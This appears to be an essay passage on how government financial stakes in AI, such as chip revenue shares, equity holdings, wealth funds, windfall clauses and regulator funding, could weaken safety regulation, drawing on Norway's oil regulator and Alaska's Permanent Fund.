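Oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, so Norway had far more reason than the United States to put money before safety. Its petroleum directorate, founded in 1972, also began by handling both safety and the management of oil resources. From 1978 its two halves reported to different ministries because the government wanted to keep safety decisions away from financial interests, according to *Dialogue* (2024), a journal published by Havtil, the Norwegian safety regulator. In 2004 the safety half became a separate agency. This changed less than it might seem, because that half already reported to the ministry responsible for labour, according to Havtil's *Our history*.

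Separation did not guarantee a strict regulator. Norway's Auditor General criticised the agency in an audit published in 2019. Havtil's *Unions react to audit* quotes one union leader who called the criticism serious but said the agency had since become noticeably firmer.

Norway has also partly reversed the separation. In 2023 it moved the safety agency to the petroleum and energy ministry, mainly to coordinate the protection of oil and gas installations after Russia's invasion of Ukraine (Havtil's *Petroleum and energy minister takes charge of PSA*). The agency kept its powers and is still separate from the directorate that manages oil resources, but the same minister now oversees both.

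Governments have paid little attention to this kind of separation in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the ministry that promotes the country's AI industry. In the United States, the Commerce Department tests AI models, licenses exports of AI chips and promotes American business. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

### How governments already profit from AI

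The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China because they could strengthen the Chinese armed forces. In April 2025 it barred Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. It relented after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from such sales. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said the government shouldn't be "gambling with our national security to raise revenue". Fortune (2025) reported that at the end of August the government still hadn't published a rule requiring the payment.

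President Trump later agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers for a 25% share. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that Trump had first asked for 50% and Huang had offered 15% (Cameron (2026), *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). They were bargaining over a price, but the size of the share would not change a purely military risk.

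The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its share of AI chip sales to China as an import tariff. It can do this because chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States for testing on their way to China (HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*). The tariff took effect on 15 January 2026 (Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026)).

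The revenue share has not raised much so far. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and has since stopped shipping them (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). A 25% share of those sales would be $600 million, which is trivial for the federal government but 60 times what Congress gave the AI Safety Institute in 2024. The revenue hasn't stopped officials from tightening other rules. Since mid-November they have restricted foreign data centres that rent computing power to China, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). But the government now loses revenue whenever it refuses a licence for the H200.

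The Intel stake is a different kind of interest. The government paid with $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded to the company, took no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most questions. It can still lose money when Intel does badly. However, any government that taxes profits already has something like a stake in every company, so the shares enlarge a conflict of interest that already existed. The US federal government taxes profits at 21%, and owning 10% of a company gives it a claim on a tenth of the after-tax profits, or another 7.9%, for a total of about 29%.

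Some governments have invested in data centres. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has put money into OpenAI and its American data-centre project, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up a company called Humain in 2025 to build data centres at home. Virginia has chosen to tax them instead, with what *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes as apparently the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Both approaches bring in more money when data centres are busy, but only a government that has invested in a data centre can also lose its investment if a new rule leaves the building half empty.

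### Would sharing the gains create new supporters?

Both politicians and companies in the United States have proposed ways to share the gains from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of shares to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly proposes an AI Horizon Fund, in which technology companies would pay for infrastructure, environmental repairs and help for workers. OpenAI has revived Sam Altman's idea of an American Equity Fund, which would give citizens a share of the returns.

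Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, explain why so many of these plans involve ownership. They argue that if AI took over all essential work and labour's share of income collapsed, only policies that spread ownership of computers, robots and other capital, or the income from it, would reduce inequality for long. If they are right, the policies that share the gains most effectively also give people the largest stake in AI's growth.

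A public fund that owned AI shares would lose money immediately and visibly if regulation lowered their price. If a proposed safety rule caused a 5% fall, a fund with $100 billion in AI shares would lose $5 billion that day. Lower tax revenue would appear later and be harder to trace to the rule. The fund could reduce this problem by gradually selling its AI shares and buying shares in other companies. Norway's wealth fund invests only abroad and owns, on average, about 1.5% of each of the world's listed companies. If AI companies made up a tenth of such a fund, the same 5% fall would reduce the fund's value by 0.5%. But during explosive growth, AI companies might make up most of the world's stock market, in which case diversification would offer little protection.

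A windfall clause would give the government a weaker financial interest. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. In their illustrative version, the company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. A company whose profits equalled 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them. The thresholds rise with the world economy, so growth wouldn't make them outdated.

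The money could go to a charity or an international body, so no finance ministry would have to count on it. But the recipients would then have a reason to want one company to dominate the world economy, because they would get a fortune if that happened and almost nothing from an industry of many moderately successful companies.

Taxes on AI vary in the same way. A tax on each use of an AI service gives the government a reason to want more use. A tax on monopoly profits brings in less if competition authorities break up the monopoly. Spending promises matter too. If Kelly's fund paid for retraining, the colleges and workers that received the money would have a reason to defend the companies behind it.

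### What Alaska's dividend did to voters

Alaska shares resource money directly with its voters. Since 1976 its constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties and similar income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Since 1982 the fund has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000.

Alaskans strongly defend this payment. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters rejected using some of the fund's earnings for the state budget, even after the fund had paid dividends. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half to reduce a deficit. Two years later he abandoned a struggling re-election campaign, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising larger dividends.

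There is much less evidence that the dividend made Alaskans oppose regulation. The state tightened its rules on preventing and cleaning up oil spills in 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there. In 2014, about 65% of voters supported making large mines near the salmon rivers of Bristol Bay harder to approve. But 62% voted against stronger protection for salmon habitat in 2018, and voters also sided with the oil companies on taxes in 2014 and 2020. The industry spent heavily in those campaigns and warned of lost jobs. Alaskans might have voted the same way without a dividend, since oil states that pay none are also friendly to the industry.

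The design of the fund may explain why the dividend had so little visible effect. The fund invests around the world, and the traditional dividend formula uses five years of its earnings. Suppose a fund of $80 billion receives $500 million a year in royalties. If a new safety rule halved the royalties, the fund would be only 0.3% smaller after a year than it would have been without the rule, and residents would barely notice the change in their dividend. If the state instead paid the royalties directly to residents, the same rule would halve their payments.

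An AI dividend could copy this design, but Alaska provides little evidence about how voters would treat a dividend they needed to live on.

### Who should pay the regulator?

How an agency gets its money also affects how freely it can act. The examples below are all American.

| Source of money | Regulator | What happens in a boom | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Securities and Exchange Commission | Budget grows only if legislators agree | Legislators can cut it after an unpopular decision |
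| Industry fees | Office of Thrift Supervision (abolished) | Income grows with the companies | The agency may fear losing its largest payers |
| Earmarked share of revenue | Colorado's oil and gas commission | Income grows with the industry's output | Rules that reduce output also reduce the budget |

The Securities and Exchange Commission collects fees on share trading that cover its costs, but Congress still decides each year how much it may spend. That is why its budget could stay flat after inflation while share prices soared in the late 1990s. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill recommended that oil companies pay for their own regulation, as telecommunications companies do. Congress could still cut the regulator's budget to please the industry, but the commission argued that later Congresses would have less reason to cut a budget that cost taxpayers nothing.

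Fees can make a regulator dependent on the companies it supervises. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and banks could to some extent choose their regulator. The large mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the agency in 2007. Washington Mutual alone supplied up to 15% of the agency's revenue before collapsing in 2008, in the largest bank failure in US history. Congress abolished the agency in the Dodd-Frank Act. An AI regulator could be even more dependent, because a handful of companies would probably pay most of the fees. It would be safer if the tax authority collected the money and no company could choose its regulator.

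Colorado's oil and gas commission gets much of its money from a levy on the value of what companies produce, but this didn't stop the state from becoming stricter. In 2019 Colorado changed the commission's legal mission from fostering oil and gas development to regulating it, and a year later the commission required most new wells to be at least 2,000 feet from homes.

A levy on the AI industry's revenue would grow with the industry without a new vote. A 0.1% levy on $100 billion in revenue would raise $100 million, and after five years of 30% annual growth it would raise $371 million. Faivre and Cen expect a tax on AI to provide steady funding for oversight, but this is optimistic for an industry whose profits could collapse. The regulator would need to save part of the money in good years to keep its staff after a crash.

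### Agreeing before anyone is rich

Promising to share a windfall is cheaper before anyone knows who will receive it. Suppose one of ten AI companies will earn an extra $1 trillion, and each is equally likely to be the one. A promise to give away 20% of it costs each company $20 billion on average, and all of them might accept that in return for public goodwill. Once the winner is known, the same promise costs that company $200 billion and the others nothing. The winner could then spend $100 billion on lawyers and lobbyists to escape the promise and still save $100 billion.

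Alaska created its Permanent Fund at about the right time, before anyone depended on the royalties that would go into it. Voters approved the fund by two to one in 1976, the year before oil began to flow through the pipeline from the state's largest field, though the state had already spent most of the $900 million it received from a 1969 sale of oil leases.

OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and reserved anything above that for the nonprofit that controlled the company. By October 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion. The company then replaced the limit with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26% of them. The nonprofit now gains even if returns stay below the old limit, but it no longer has a claim on everything above it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have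 objected, let the change go ahead after negotiating conditions.

An arrangement lasts longer when more people have to agree to undo it. A cabinet secretary's order split the American offshore regulator, and a later order partly reunited it. In 2010 Congress guaranteed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a share of the Federal Reserve's money so that its funding wouldn't depend on annual budget votes, but in 2025 Congress cut the maximum share by almost half. Alaska's politicians have ignored the legal formula for the state oil fund's dividend since 2016, because it is only an ordinary law. They have not spent the fund's principal, which is protected by a state constitution that can't be amended without voters' approval.

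A constitutional rule can be too rigid for an economy that doubles every 2.6 years, but it could set a percentage, as Alaska did, instead of a sum of money. The rule would also need people to defend it. Alaskans have defended their fund partly because it pays them, and an AI fund that paid every citizen would probably be just as hard to abolish. But the payments would also give citizens a reason to resist rules that slowed AI, unless most of the fund's money was invested outside AI.
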